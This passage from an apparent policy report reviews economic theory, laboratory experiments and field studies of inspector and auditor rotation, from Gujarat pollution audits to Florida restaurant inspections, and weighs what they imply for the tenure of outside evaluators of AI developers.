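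Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion also leaves out tenure. An authority employs a supervisor to watch a company. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence against the company and can hide it, but she cannot invent any. If the evidence would cost the company 100, it would pay up to 100 for her silence, so the authority has to offer her a reward of about as much for revealing it. But De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that models of this kind usually assume both parties to a corrupt deal can enforce it. No court would enforce such a deal, so in practice the supervisor has to trust the company to pay.

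Repeated dealings can supply the trust, so tenure matters in the theory. Suppose a lenient report is worth 100 a year to a company, and an overseer wants 60 for writing one. The company values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today, and if it fails to pay, that overseer never writes it another lenient report. The company then does better to keep its promise as long as the price is no more than 0.9 × 100, or 90, so the overseer can believe it will pay 60. Now suppose there is an even chance each year that someone who knows nothing of earlier deals replaces her. The limit drops to 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45, which is less than she wants. The company no longer has enough reason to pay her, so she has no reason to write the lenient report.

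Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, bases a theory of capture on repeated interaction. How far an agency drifts towards capture depends on how much the political authority, the regulator and the company each care about the future, and on what each knows. De Chiara and Schwarz describe the paper's aim as explaining why regulation gets less efficient over time. In this account, the relationship between agency and industry is what ages, so replacing one official might do little if her successor inherits the agency's understanding with the industry.

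De Chiara and Schwarz's own model is even less encouraging for rotation. In each period a company seeks approval for a new product that might be dangerous, and a short-term expert looks for evidence of danger. Without evidence the authority approves the product, because the expected damage is smaller than the benefit. An expert who hides what she found may later get a well-paid job at the company. Unlike a bribe, the job is public, so the next expert can see that leniency is rewarded. In the numerical example above, this would bring the limit back from 45 to 90, however often the overseers changed. Short terms may even make the problem worse, since they leave more people looking for their next job, though this is an inference not tested in the model.

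There is some evidence that oversight is affected when companies hire their overseers. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that these patents received fewer citations. But they also cite Kempf's finding that the more accurate credit analysts at Moody's were more likely to move to the banks whose deals they rated. Companies may hire overseers for their skill as well as their leniency, and the prospect of such a job can make overseers work harder.

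For this reason they prefer a conditional ban, under which an expert may not join the company if she reported no evidence against it. This fits AI badly, because an evaluator who honestly finds a safe model safe would lose the right to work for its developer. A developer also decides how safe its model is, and De Chiara and Schwarz find that a conditional ban is less attractive when the company can affect the risk, because the company may then invest too little in safety so that it can hire experts more often.

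DeAngelo's 1981 work explains why an overseer might be lenient with a company that has promised her nothing. Suppose a first audit costs the auditor 140, because she has to learn how the client works, and each later one costs 100. A competitor would also have to spend 140 on a first audit, so the auditor can charge perhaps 130 from the second year on and still keep the client. If the client dismisses her, she loses the 30 a year she earns above cost. DeAngelo noted that auditors compete for this income by bidding below cost for the first year. DeAngelo also argued that having many clients protects an auditor's independence, because she has more to lose from a reputation for leniency. An AI evaluator with only four possible clients has less of that protection.

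This theory predicts that an auditor with a fixed term will become stricter in her last year. If the rules force her out after five years, she has four more years of income to protect in her first year and none in her last. An overseer who hopes for a job at the company would be tempted to become more lenient as the term ends.

Capture can happen even without favours. *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger, 2020) extends a model by Agrell and Gautier in which a regulator uses research funded by a company because that is cheaper than producing its own. The company decides what to study and what to publish. In AI, a public body might rely on a developer's evaluations in the same way. New staff with the same budget would probably rely on them just as much, so rotating staff would not help.

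### Fading attention

Habituation makes an overseer notice less, but leaves her just as willing to report what she does notice. The kinds of errors she misses should distinguish habituation from capture. A captured overseer overlooks things that would embarrass the company, while a habituated one also overlooks mistakes that make the company look worse than it is, such as a miscounted test that overstates how often a model leaked private data. An authority could check this by planting both kinds of errors in the material she reviews and seeing which ones she catches.

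### A worked example

Learning improves discovery with time and fading attention reduces it, so the best tenure depends on the speed of each. The following formula combines them. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any real overseer performs:

D(t) = (1 − 0.5e^(−t)) × e^(−0.1t)

D(t) is the share of faults that an overseer detects after t years with the same company. The expression in brackets represents learning. It starts at 0.5, because a newcomer finds half the faults, and approaches 1 as she gets to know the company. The other term represents attention, which falls by almost 10% a year. Detection rises from 0.50 to a peak near 0.77 after 1.7 years, then falls to 0.60 after five years.

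The best time to replace her is the one that maximizes average detection over her whole tenure, rather than the peak, because her successor would start again at 0.50. That average is 0.65 if overseers change every year, about 0.72 if they change every three years, and 0.59 if they stay for ten, so three years is roughly the best choice.

The formula so far holds only if what the overseer learns stays true. Now suppose the developer releases a new model every year that makes everything she has learned obsolete, while her attention keeps fading. She detects an average of 65% of the faults in her first year and 59% in her second, when she knows as little as a newcomer and looks less carefully. The shortest tenure therefore gives the highest average detection rate. The table also includes an intermediate case in which 70% of what she has learned still applies after each new version.

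| Length of tenure | All knowledge carries over | 70% carries over | None carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 years | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 years | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With these numbers, a second year is worthwhile only if more than about 36% of her knowledge survives the new version. That threshold depends on how fast her attention fades. Her attention might not fade steadily, since a new model could make an experienced evaluator curious again. If each release fully restored her attention and wiped out her knowledge, every year would average 0.65 and tenure would make no difference.

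If a predecessor's notes let a newcomer start at 0.70 instead of 0.50, and all knowledge carries over, the best tenure shortens to about two years and average detection rises to 0.79. In this example, a good handover improves detection more than choosing the right length of tenure does. But notes about a model that no longer exists would not give the newcomer that start.

The formula leaves out capture. If it included a decline in overseers' willingness to report over time, the optimal tenure would be shorter, unless overseers kept quiet in the hope of a job they could get only by leaving.

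### What survives a new version

The outcome in the example depends on how much knowledge carries over, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI evaluators. Benkard estimated it for an aircraft, the Lockheed L-1011. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, a variant with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo compartment, in the same plants as the original. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production experience carried over between the two, and that the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the old type would have. That setback was surprisingly large for such similar aircraft, and Benkard regards 70% as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different one.

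The middle column of the table uses this 70% only to illustrate an intermediate case. Building a fuselage has little in common with finding a fault in a language model, and a model's successor may differ from it in ways that no list of parts would show.

David and Brachet argue that losing an experienced worker does less harm when new technology makes old experience obsolete. Rapid change is therefore a reason to doubt the value of stable membership, although people often cite it as a reason to have a standing body. The argument applies only to knowledge that change makes obsolete.

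A particular exploit is the clearest example of knowledge that goes out of date. An evaluator may know a prompt that gets one model to explain how to make a weapon, but the developer can fix the flaw in the next release, often because she reported it. A test score can go out of date just as easily, as the results from the UK institute's hardest cyber range showed. Old knowledge of this kind can be worse than none if an evaluator skips a test because of it.

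Other findings still partly hold when models are replaced. The elite premium in Facchini's study persisted in later models, though its size and form changed. Someone who had seen this would know to look for it again and to measure it in more than one way. Skill at designing tests probably stays useful longer than any single result for the same reason.

Knowledge of the developer should last longest. An evaluator may have learned that a company tests thoroughly but gives its testers too little time, that one team answers questions frankly while another refers them all to lawyers, or that the company did not keep last year's promise to log which model answered each request. A new model version alone does not make this knowledge outdated, because it does not depend on the model's parameters. Other changes can, for instance when a safety team resigns or a new owner changes the release process.

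Records can easily preserve promises, and they should, because an overseer can use a promise only by producing its wording and date. Records are less suited to preserving judgments about whom to believe. An official may hesitate to write that a company's head of safety exaggerates, particularly in a file the company might later read.

A body could therefore change its testers often and keep the staff who deal with the developer for longer. Theory suggests this has a serious drawback, because the staff who stay would have the most contact with the developer, the most opportunity to exchange favours and the best prospects of a job there. The body would then get its longest-lasting knowledge from the staff most at risk of capture. Having a rotating colleague read the same evidence, or making staff pay independent of the developer, might reduce that risk without losing the knowledge.

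### Predictions to check

If a study found more reported faults in an overseer's first years than later, almost any mixture of these mechanisms could explain the result. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to know what happens when a member leaves, when a term is about to end, or when someone else examines the same material. Experimenters can set up these comparisons in a laboratory, and inspectors' assignments and auditor rotation rules sometimes create them in the field.

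| Mechanism | Expected pattern | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Overseers find more in their first years, then level off | The gain is smaller after a major change to the product |
| Loss of knowledge | Discovery falls when an experienced member leaves | The fall is smaller where records are good |
| Fading attention | Overseers miss more familiar faults each year | They miss errors that hurt the company as well as those that help it, and a second reader catches them |
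| Income from a retained client | Reports are lenient while renewal is possible | Reports become stricter in the last year of a fixed term |
| Hope of a job | Reports are lenient before an overseer leaves | The leniency continues under rotation and is greater where the company often hires overseers |
| An agency growing close to industry | Reports become milder as the agency ages | New members are soon as mild as old ones |
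| Reliance on the company's research | Overseers miss what the company did not study | A larger testing budget helps more than new staff |

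## Controlled experiments

Companies and overseers partly choose each other, which makes the effect of tenure hard to isolate. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who keeps the same partner and who gets a new one, so a later difference in behaviour is probably due to that choice. Economists and accounting researchers have used such experiments mostly to study whether new overseers are more honest, and psychologists have used them to study whether people who have worked together before do better work.

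### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. An audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, should have cost around 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

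The researchers enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges carried out unannounced *backchecks*, repeating a random 20% of the readings at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

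Towards the end of the second year, the technicians also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

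About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

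The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence about the bonus, since the pollution auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when it began. But every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this comparison is not randomised.

The experiment shows even less about tenure, because the researchers did not randomly assign long-serving auditors to some plants and new ones to others. State rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The rule may have reduced them, but it clearly was not enough to prevent them. An auditor who has to leave one plant still needs another to hire her, and a reputation for leniency helps her get hired.

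Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. Better reporting therefore did not require different auditors. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments of more than a year may be preferable where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. An auditor of an AI developer is likely to need that time.

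An oversight body could copy the backchecks by having a second team repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, but the second team would have to test the same version of the model. In Gujarat, the median gap between an audit and its backcheck was ten days, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o lasted about four days.

### Bribes between partners and strangers

The economist Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation on its own in a laboratory, after the German federal government decided to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) gives the fullest description, and the final version appeared as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Participants, mostly students, played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery.

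In each round, the firm could pay a fee of two talers, the currency of the game, to offer the official a bribe of up to nine talers. The experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and one that favoured the firm but cost each of the 16 other participants three talers. An accepted bribe had a 0.3% chance of being discovered, in which case both players lost everything they had earned.

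Suppose the firm offers six talers. If the official accepts and favours the firm, each ends the round with 48. If she accepts but decides honestly, she gets 54 and the firm gets 28. In a single encounter she earns more by taking the money and deciding honestly, so the firm has no reason to pay her. A firm that meets the same official every round can stop paying if she does this once, which gives her a reason to keep her side of the bargain.

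Abbink compared fixed pairs with pairs that the computer reshuffled every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Reshuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of rounds with the harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra offer after a harmful decision, compared with an honest one | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Reshuffling cut the average offer by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Officials also reciprocated less often when they received an offer. This fits the theory that repeated dealings build the trust that corrupt bargains depend on. Even with rotation, though, officials still chose the harmful option in one round out of seven.

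The comparison was not randomized. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with 36 people, while 54 others played the reshuffled version. The official also had nothing to learn about the firm, so a long relationship could help them collude but could not make her better at her job. Abbink points out that the game leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and lost familiarity with current cases.

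Players in this game learned nothing about what happened in other pairs, so the game did not test De Chiara and Schwarz's main reason for doubting rotation, which is that new overseers can see a company hire a lenient predecessor. The few people who evaluate advanced AI models would probably hear about such hires.

Later experiments gave broadly similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that participants in both countries who played officials returned favours less often when they faced strangers. The German participants who played firms seemed to expect this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials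 accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

### Auditors and managers

An auditor, unlike the overseer in the bribery game, has to work out whether the other side is telling the truth. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, had participants play auditors and managers under a rotation rule, a retention rule, both or neither. A retention rule bars a company from dismissing its auditor for a set time, which in theory protects an honest auditor from being punished by the manager for an unfavourable report.

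Participants who played auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour under the two sets of rules that included rotation. Retention without rotation did not have the same effect. When no rule forced a change, many managers chose to keep the same auditor and received more favourable reports. These managers also invested more, so the lasting relationships had some economic value even though the reports were less independent.

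*The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) found that rotation could have opposite effects depending on what auditors were looking for. In each round, a manager chose aggressive or conservative financial reporting and told the auditor which, but could lie. The auditor then chose a low-effort or a thorough audit. The low-effort audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager had been conservative and the worst if the manager had been aggressive.

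According to Accounting Today's *Study Questions Impact of Audit Firm Rotation on Auditor Skepticism*, 226 college students played 20 rounds of a game, half with the same partner throughout and half with a new one each round. They did not know the game was about auditing. The researchers asked half of the students playing auditors to judge how likely the manager was to be honest, and the other half how likely the manager was to be dishonest. INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism* also gives the share of rounds in which the manager reported aggressively and the auditor put in little effort, the combination most likely to let a bad report through.

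| What auditors judged | Partner | Low-effort audits | Aggressive reporting with a low-effort audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Same throughout | 64% | 33% |
| Honesty | New each round | 53% | 23% |
| Dishonesty | Same throughout | 54% | 25% |
| Dishonesty | New each round | 64% | 38% |

Rotation helped auditors who were told to look for honesty and hurt those told to look for dishonesty. Averaged over both groups, it made almost no difference to either measure. Auditors who kept their partner and looked for dishonesty did about as well as those who changed partners and looked for honesty.

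In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, an article for accountants, Bowlin and colleagues attribute this to confidence. An auditor who knows a manager feels able to find support for whatever possibility she is considering, so she finds reasons to trust him when considering whether he is honest and reasons to suspect him when considering whether he is lying. A new auditor has less information to draw on in either case. The journal published a one-page correction to the study in 2024, which is worth checking before relying on the exact percentages.

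Red-teamers, like the auditors who looked for dishonesty, start by assuming that something is wrong, so they might also do better with a developer they know. But the participants were judging another person's statement, and the result probably applies better to evaluators reading a developer's safety report than to those attacking the model directly.

Van Elten (2018), in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, gives another reason to doubt that familiarity always makes auditors lenient. In the experiment, 240 students played a game in the roles of investor, manager and auditor, with the auditor negotiating with the manager on the investor's behalf. Van Elten varied whether auditors rotated and how much power they had over the manager. Auditors who stayed formed closer relationships with managers, but also paid more attention to the investor's interests and were more willing to reject the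 outcome of a negotiation. These benefits disappeared when the auditor had too little power.

This differs from what Dopuch and colleagues found. In van Elten's game, the two sides exchanged messages and had to negotiate, so a good relationship could serve a purpose besides trading favours. The condition about power matters for AI because developers usually decide how much access outside evaluators get. An evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill for that access may grow close to the developer over time without gaining the benefits of a long relationship.

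### Groups that know who knows what

Oversight usually involves a team, and its members may know each other as well as the company. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term *transactive memory* in the 1980s for a shared system in which each person remembers part of what a group needs and knows whom to ask for the rest. In an AI testing team, one member may know how to get around safety filters and another how to read the logs. Neither has to learn the other's speciality, provided both know who covers what.

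Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the value of such knowledge in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught students to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, all the students assembled the radio in groups of three without instructions. Those who had trained together stayed in the same group, while those who had trained alone met their partners for the first time. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes, but were not noticeably faster.

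The researchers also watched recordings of the groups at work, looking for members who remembered different parts of the task, coordinated smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge. These signs of transactive memory were stronger in the groups that had trained together, and statistically they accounted for those groups' better performance.

People who train together might also do better because they get along better or have learned how to work in a group. In a later experiment, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then moved them to new groups for the test. If general teamwork skills had produced the advantage, these people should have kept it, but they did about as badly as people who had trained alone. A team-building exercise for people who had trained alone did not help much either.

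Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky then asked whether people need to train together, in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training* (2000). They trained people separately but gave each group written information about which member was good at which part of the task. These groups performed about as well as those that had trained together. A good record of who knows what may replace some shared experience, at least for a task as small as building a radio. Members of a new red team could easily try this by exchanging short accounts of what they have tested before and how well it went.

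Argote and colleagues studied turnover in *Group Learning Curves* (1995) by having groups of three fold paper products over six periods. Some groups kept the same members, while in others a newcomer replaced one member after each period. Both kinds of group became more productive with practice, but the stable groups produced more and their lead grew over time. A group that loses a member every period has to keep replacing knowledge that a stable group can build on.

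Staggered terms replace only some members at a time. The closest laboratory test of this is *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* (2007), in which Kyle Lewis and colleagues compared groups that kept all their members with groups that changed some or all of them. In groups that changed only some members, those who remained tended to keep their old division of work even when it did not suit the newcomer's abilities, and this hurt the group's performance. The problem shrank when the researchers had the remaining members think about what the group collectively knew before they started work with the newcomer.

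On an oversight panel, staggered terms could therefore preserve an outdated division of work along with useful knowledge. If a biology expert replaces the only member who understands cyber attacks, the others may still expect the newcomer to cover cyber attacks. A panel could reduce this risk by reassigning responsibilities whenever its membership changes, instead of giving each newcomer the predecessor's job.

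### Two kinds of familiarity

The experiments on bribery and auditing mostly favour rotating people, with important exceptions, while those on group memory favour keeping groups together. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different relationships. Abbink separated officials from the firms they dealt with, and Liang and colleagues separated group members from one another. A testing institute could keep a team together but send it to a different developer, so that its members still know each other's strengths but have no history with that developer.

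This would work best for skills that apply to any developer's models. The team would still lose what it knew about the old developer, and the experiments on group memory do not measure how valuable that knowledge is. Because there are only a few leading developers, the team would soon return to one it had tested before. Returning after several years might restore some of the old knowledge, and possibly some of the old loyalties.

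The experiments also measured different outcomes, so a 67% fall in harmful decisions can't be fairly compared with fewer mistakes in a radio. If rotation raised the share of discovered faults that overseers report from 80% to 95%, audit quality in DeAngelo's sense would improve unless discovery fell by more than about 16%. None of these experiments measured discovery and reporting separately while changing only tenure, so they can't show whether rotating AI overseers would reduce discovery enough to outweigh any gain in reporting.

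The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence because the auditors, factories and penalties were real and the researchers could check the audits against independent measurements. It supports changing who selects and pays overseers, and checking their work, before limiting how long they stay. The laboratory studies give reason to expect rotation to reduce deliberate favours, but much less reason to expect it to improve detection.

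### From students to AI evaluators

Abbink's participants earned an average of 35.61 marks, about €18, for an hour and a half. They risked that money but not their careers, and no firm could offer them a job. Professional evaluators have more to gain from a developer's goodwill and more to lose if a colleague exposes a false report. The experiments cannot show which of these matters more.

Time is a larger difference, because the experiments compare a brief acquaintance with almost none. A participant who changes partners every few minutes hardly gets to know anybody, while an evaluator on a three-year term certainly would. Twenty rounds with one partner take an hour and a half, which is far shorter than ten years with one developer and probably too short for the slow loss of attention that critics of long tenure worry about.

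The tasks also stayed the same. Students who had learned to build a radio built the same kind of radio a week later, but an evaluator may return to find a different model. A radio also has a correct design, so the researchers could count errors against it. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's faults, and a newcomer with unusual ideas might find a fault that a well-coordinated team would miss.

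None of these experiments used AI evaluators. A direct test would need several versions of a model in which researchers had planted known faults, some carried over from the previous version and some new. They could randomly assign returning and new testers to each version and give half of each group the earlier records. Separate counts of the faults testers found and the faults they reported would help distinguish lost skill from reluctance to report faults. Recruitment might be the hardest part, because many supposedly new testers would already know the developer.

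## When the same inspector returns

Long relationships in the laboratory lasted an hour and a half, whereas the records of government agencies and audit firms cover inspectors returning to the same factory, restaurant or medical-device plant over several years, with real consequences for the people who ran it. Nobody assigned these inspectors at random, so researchers who use the records have to rule out reasons other than the relationship why a returning inspector might report less, most obviously that the site has improved since her last visit.

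### Factory audits for global brands

Companies that buy clothes or toys from factories abroad usually require them to follow a code of conduct covering matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety. Many hire private *social auditors* to check compliance. The checks can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*).

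Their study uses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. About 70% of the audits took place in China. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, and 15% of the audit teams included someone who had audited the same factory before.

The analysis uses *factory fixed effects*, so it compares each factory only with itself. Suppose one factory usually has 12 violations and another usually has 3, and returning auditors happen to go mostly to the second. A simple average would make returning auditors look lenient. Fixed effects instead compare each factory's total when a former auditor was on the team with that factory's usual total. Differences between factories that stay the same over time, such as industry or country, can't distort the result.

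Improvement over time could still explain the difference between returning auditors and newcomers. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit to 6.6 at its second and 5.4 at its third, and returning auditors only conduct second or later audits. Short and colleagues therefore accounted for how many audits a factory had already had. In effect, they compared a second audit by a returning auditor with a second audit by a newcomer.

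After these adjustments, teams with a former auditor reported 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5). Other features of an audit made more difference.

| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The team includes a former auditor of the factory | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team has men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
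| The longest-serving member has six years with the audit company, instead of two | 9% more |
| The best-trained member has taken nine courses, instead of two | About one more violation per audit |

The effect of a returning auditor is also uncertain. Short and colleagues repeated the analysis on four parts of the data, and the estimate was always negative, but in two of the four it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. One of those two left out every factory's first audit, which arguably makes the comparison fairer because a first audit can't include a returning auditor. The estimated drop in that analysis was just under 3%.

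The effect of payment was about twice as large and held up in all four checks. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that paid had usually not picked a lenient auditor for itself, which factories in Gujarat could do.

Experience in the job had the opposite effect from familiarity with the site. The expected number of violations rose from 6.14 when the longest-serving auditor had two years with the company to 6.71 when that auditor had six, then levelled off. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn tricks of the trade, such as how to detect child labour when no children are working on the day of the audit, and these tricks are useful at any factory.

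An auditor who returns to a factory after a year has also gained a year of experience. By these estimates, the two effects nearly cancel early in a career, because going from two years of experience to three adds 3.6% and returning takes away 4%. After six years, more experience adds nothing, so only the loss remains. An auditor who moves to a different factory gains the experience without the loss. But several managers said that a returning auditor works faster because she knows the building and the staff.

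Short and colleagues could not tell why returning auditors reported fewer problems. The auditors may have rechecked the problems they had found before and missed new ones, or they may have come to see things as the factory's managers did.

### Restaurant inspections in Florida

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) uses a much larger set of records to separate some of these causes. The records cover 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 state inspectors from July 2003 to March 2010. The inspectors came unannounced and checked 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers. In 27% of inspections, the inspector was new to the restaurant.

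New inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. A restaurant's count jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on her second visit, changed little on her later visits, and jumped again when another inspector replaced her. Permanent improvements cannot explain this pattern, because the count would not have jumped again if the restaurant had fixed its problems.

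The gap does not seem to come from the agency sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, because a restaurant's violations at one inspection hardly affected its chance of seeing a new inspector at the next. Jin and Lee also looked at changes of inspector that followed from retirements and new hires in the area, which do not depend on how clean any one restaurant is. For these changes, the gap was about the same for the two more serious categories of violation and larger for minor ones.

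### Why Jin and Lee reject capture

Restaurants in Florida had little to gain from a corrupt inspector. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861, so the expected fine was about $14 per inspection. A separate branch of the agency set the fines, and restaurants could appeal. Jin and Lee add that a restaurant willing to bribe an inspector would have reason to do so on the first visit, when the inspector finds the most violations.

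The small fines are a better argument against bribery than the timing, which doesn't account for the risk of offering a bribe to a stranger. In Abbink's laboratory game, fixed partners exchanged more favours than strangers did. Jin and Lee did not test for capture directly, for example by checking whether the gap was wider at restaurants with more to lose. An inspector may also go easy on an owner she has come to like, without any payment. The evidence makes bribery an unlikely explanation for the gap at Florida's restaurants, but it is weak evidence about an AI developer for whom a bad report could delay a major release.

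### Targeted compliance and attention

Jin and Lee favour two other explanations. In the first, which they call *targeted compliance*, the restaurant puts its effort where its inspector looks. If she is stricter about bathrooms than about food temperature, the staff scrub the bathrooms and neglect the refrigerator. A new inspector who cares about temperature then finds violations that had been there for some time. In the second, the inspector looks less carefully once she knows the restaurant. She checks everywhere on her first visit, but on her second she goes mainly to the spots where she found problems.

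To separate the two explanations, Jin and Lee used each inspector's inspections of all restaurants to estimate how strict she usually was with each category of violation (critical violations, risk factors and non-critical violations). If restaurants prepare for the inspector they expect, they should be badly prepared for one who is stricter than her predecessor, and the bigger the difference, the worse prepared they should be. But an inspector's attention on a first visit should not depend on who came before her.

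Targeted compliance was small by this measure. A new inspector who was 65% stricter than her predecessor about critical violations found only 1.9% more of them than she would have if the restaurant had been expecting her. There was no effect for risk factors and weak evidence of the opposite effect for non-critical violations. After allowing for these differences, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than her predecessor would have on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this difference to attention, which would account for roughly half to two thirds of the original gap.

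However, nobody observed where the inspectors looked or for how long. Jin and Lee use "attention" for the part of the gap that remained after they accounted for everything they could measure. That remainder could include some targeted compliance, because each category contains many items and a restaurant could learn which ones its inspector cares about. To check, they repeated the analysis for four common items. New inspectors reported 16.7% more violations for labels and date marks, 10.8% more for cross-contamination of food, and 9.0% more for dirty surfaces that do not touch food. For dirty surfaces that do touch food, the increase was only 3.8%, compared with 12.7% for the category as a whole. Jin and Lee conclude that restaurants' catering to particular items explains only a small fraction of the gap, although, judging by the 3.8% figure, it may explain a good deal more for some items.

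Two other findings suggest that the count depended on the inspector's effort as well as on the state of the kitchen. Inspectors reported almost 4% fewer violations for every inspection they had already done that day. Those who had done 30 or fewer inspections since the records began reported 18% to 27% more violations than their colleagues.

The finding about novices conflicts with the factory audits, in which experience increased the number of violations reported. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which new government inspectors wrote up everything because they lacked the confidence to judge which violations mattered. But Florida's novices reported about as large an excess of critical violations as of non-critical ones, so they were not just adding trivial items. The results may differ because a factory auditor has to uncover things that managers hide, such as false payroll records,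 while a restaurant inspector can find much of what matters by looking carefully and following the form. Testing an AI model for hidden faults is probably more like the factory audit.

In Florida, the largest drop in the count came between an inspector's first and second visits, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that attention fades steadily. Each later visit lowered the count by no more than about 2%. Even at 2% per visit, it would take nine more visits to produce a decline as large as the first. If AI evaluators behaved the same way, limiting them to three assessments instead of five would do little good, and most of the benefit would come from having someone new take part each time.

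Florida's newcomers found more faults than inspectors who knew the site, although the worked example also assumed that newcomers would at first find fewer. A kitchen can be understood in one visit with a standard form, so a returning inspector has little more to learn. An evaluator has more to learn about an AI system, so a second assessment might benefit from the first in a way that an inspector's second visit did not.

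### Simulating random assignment

Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate what would happen if the agency assigned inspectors at random within each district. The share of inspections by someone new would rise from 27% to more than 80%. Inspectors would report 17.6% more critical violations, 14.8% more risk factors and 11.3% more non-critical violations, mostly because of the extra attention on first visits.

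A second simulation kept the existing assignments but made every inspector as strict as the strictest one. Critical violations rose from 1.6 per inspection to 5.0, an increase about 12 times as large as the one from random assignment. An inspector's strictness therefore mattered far more than whether she had been there before. But the strictest inspector is not necessarily the most accurate, and nobody knows how many of the additional violations would pose a real danger to diners. Giving every inspector average strictness instead slightly reduced the number of reported violations.

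The simulations don't account for other changes in behaviour. A restaurant that could no longer guess which inspector was coming might keep the whole kitchen clean, and reported violations would then fall because the policy had worked. Random assignment would also add travel time. Florida's inspectors usually worked near their homes, with 80% to 90% of their inspections in four postcode areas, and the agency already had too few staff to inspect every restaurant twice a year as the law required.

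### Device recalls as an independent check

The factory and restaurant studies count only what inspectors report. For an independent sign of what inspectors miss, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tracked whether medical device plants later had a product recalled because of a defect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects these plants, normally every two years.

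In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017), a trade report on the research, Ball calls recalls more objective than violation counts because they are hard to manipulate. Patients and doctors who use a faulty device can notice the fault whatever the inspector's mood or loyalty. Recalls are still an imperfect measure, since some faults never come to light and some companies recall products more readily than others.

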